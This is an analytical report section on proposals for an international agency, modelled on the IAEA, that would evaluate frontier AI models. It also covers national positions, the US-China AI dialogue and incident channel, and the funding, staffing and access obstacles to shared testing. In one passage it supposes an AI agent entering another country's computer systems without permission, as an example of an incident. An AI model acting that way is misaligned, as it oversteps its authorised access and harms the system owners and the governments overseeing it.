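Proposals for an international agency similar to the IAEA became popular in 2023, when supporters included academics, AI companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) offers a detailed version based on evaluations. The agency would set safety standards for frontier models, monitor whether developers followed them, and help countries share the benefits of AI. The IAEA combines similar tasks for nuclear energy.

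Belfield expects the agency to grow gradually out of the national testing institutes. The table compares his five phases with what had happened by November 2026.

| Phase | Belfield's plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Institutes test the next generation of frontier models, with CBRN and cybersecurity as likely subjects | Some institutes test frontier models, but the Network's joint exercises contained no CBRN task |
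| 2 | Institutes share data, staff and methods | The Network has published guidance on automated evaluations |
| 3 | Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits | Developers still set their own thresholds |
| 4 | An agency monitors whether developers keep their commitments | Outside researchers have scored company reports but have no official powers |
| 5 | Inspectors audit data centres | No international inspections appear to have begun |

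The proposal is less far-fetched than its name suggests, because its early phases resemble work already under way. But institutes can share guidance without giving up any authority. Allowing foreign inspectors to enter a data centre or test an unreleased model would be a much larger step for governments.

Critics argue that governments do not agree on how dangerous frontier AI is, whereas they did agree about nuclear technology when the IAEA began in 1957. Belfield replies that the main governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that independent evaluations would provide evidence about specific risks. This reply works for an agency that begins by doing research but is less convincing for one that can stop a release. Almost two years after Belfield wrote, the panel still considered the chemical and biological risk poorly understood, and members that interpreted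 the evidence differently would struggle to agree on when the agency should act.

Critics also argue that inspectors can measure uranium but cannot track software, which people can copy instantly. Belfield accepts this for finished models but points out that training requires large data centres, many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each nuclear-related product that governments control. Inspectors could therefore monitor the largest training runs.

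They would still have trouble with models people had already downloaded. Belfield also acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if developers could train powerful models with less computing power or spread the work over many sites. But the ease of copying software partly helps evaluation, because several laboratories could test exact copies of the same model at the same time, provided the developer agreed and each laboratory kept its copy secure.

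Some critics also consider the IAEA a failure and therefore a bad model. But Belfield cites its success in agreeing on safeguards and detecting violations, and notes that 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to it. When the agency lost access in Iran, it could report the problem but not correct it, which supports part of each argument. An AI testing agency might similarly expose a company that refused an evaluation, but governments would have to impose any penalty.

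Belfield would allow only countries with certified rules on frontier AI to import the most advanced chips. This would give countries a strong reason to cooperate and put pressure on governments that host AI companies. It could also make the agency look like an extension of American export controls, especially because the same paper proposes a US-led project to develop frontier AI. China would have little reason to trust an agency that might control its access to chips while its main competitor built the leading models.

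Belfield also discusses a less intrusive alternative, an International AI Organisation that would certify countries and leave governments to regulate their own companies. It would resemble the UN's civil aviation agency. It could check whether a national AI testing institute had qualified staff, kept proper records and acted independently of the companies it tested. This would require less access to secret test questions and unreleased models. But a country could run a competent institute and still ignore its findings, so certification would also have to cover how the government used them.

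### What the main governments want

The United States has shown little interest in giving the UN authority over frontier models. The White House adviser it sent to the Global Dialogue emphasised economic growth and wider use of AI. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order creating a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues also note that it does not directly mention testing and gives NIST, which houses the US testing centre, only a consultative role.

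China has been more willing to propose international bodies. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Participants in the Brookings discussion observed that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and regarded the event as more about appearances than firm commitments. Chinese officials present the organisation mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation, so it is not an inspection agency.

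A Chinese state research institute made a more directly relevant proposal at ITU's July summit, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarking resources. The Network's institutes could test this offer with a modest first step, such as running the same public benchmark as a Chinese laboratory and exchanging the logs.

The European Union told the Global Dialogue that governments need a credible, independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU could use its powers under the AI Act to contribute test results to a shared system without waiting for a new agency. Other governments might then worry that European rules determined which risks everyone tested for.

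Developing countries do not have a single position, but their governments and experts often ask for training, computing power and a larger role in decisions. The location of meetings can make it harder for them to take part. Linda Bonyo, who leads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, pointed out that discussions of AI governance are disproportionately concentrated in Geneva.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

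In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the next round would take place by November. The ChinaTechNews article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, in which Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them an "AI Dialogue".

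The difference in names need not matter, since the rest of the two texts is very similar. Disagreement over what counts as an incident would be more serious. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and technical staff to run the channel. One such incident might be an AI agent from one country entering computer systems in the other without permission.

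The talks could also cover test methods. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would connect American and Chinese officials directly, which the Network cannot do without Chinese membership. But "best practices" could mean a detailed method or only general advice.

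Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports no result on test methods. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both leaders want AI regulations, but not what those regulations would contain. Shortly before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

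The United States also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Such competition does not rule out cooperation on tests, but it limits what either side will reveal. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, suggested the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship currently allows.

Talks between two governments can cover military uses of AI, which the UN panel cannot. But other countries would have no part in choosing the methods. If American and Chinese officials agreed on a reporting format, they could publish it for the UN panel to comment on, without releasing any test questions or results.

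### Obstacles for all three options

Funding would limit any of these arrangements. The UN panel acknowledges that it could not have done its work without support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. The panel was only reviewing research, which costs much less than testing models. A network could begin with a small budget, but members would have to pay for staff time and meetings even when their own budgets were shrinking.

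Finding suitable staff could be harder than finding money. Three people helped edit and draft the panel's first report, and UN bodies lent nine others as rapporteurs. The rapporteurs came from bodies such as ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office, but none came from WHO, the IAEA or UNODA, whose expertise CBRN evaluations need. A new agency would have to compete with companies and national institutes for many of the same engineers and weapons specialists, which could weaken the institutes it relied on.

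Companies and their home governments would still control access to models. The American arrangement allows up to 30 days before release, but the 2026 laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks. An international team could not complete a similar trial in that time, even if its method, laboratory and participants were ready on the first day. It could run a benchmark or a short planning trial before release and start the longer study afterwards, but a dangerous result would then come too late to prevent publication of an open-weight model.

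Governments duplicate work partly because they distrust one another. Suppose 20 governments each want ten new models a year tested for all four CBRN hazards. If each government runs every test itself, they need 800 evaluations a year. If they share results and have two institutes test each model for each hazard, they need 80. Each government that still insisted on running every test itself would add another 40.
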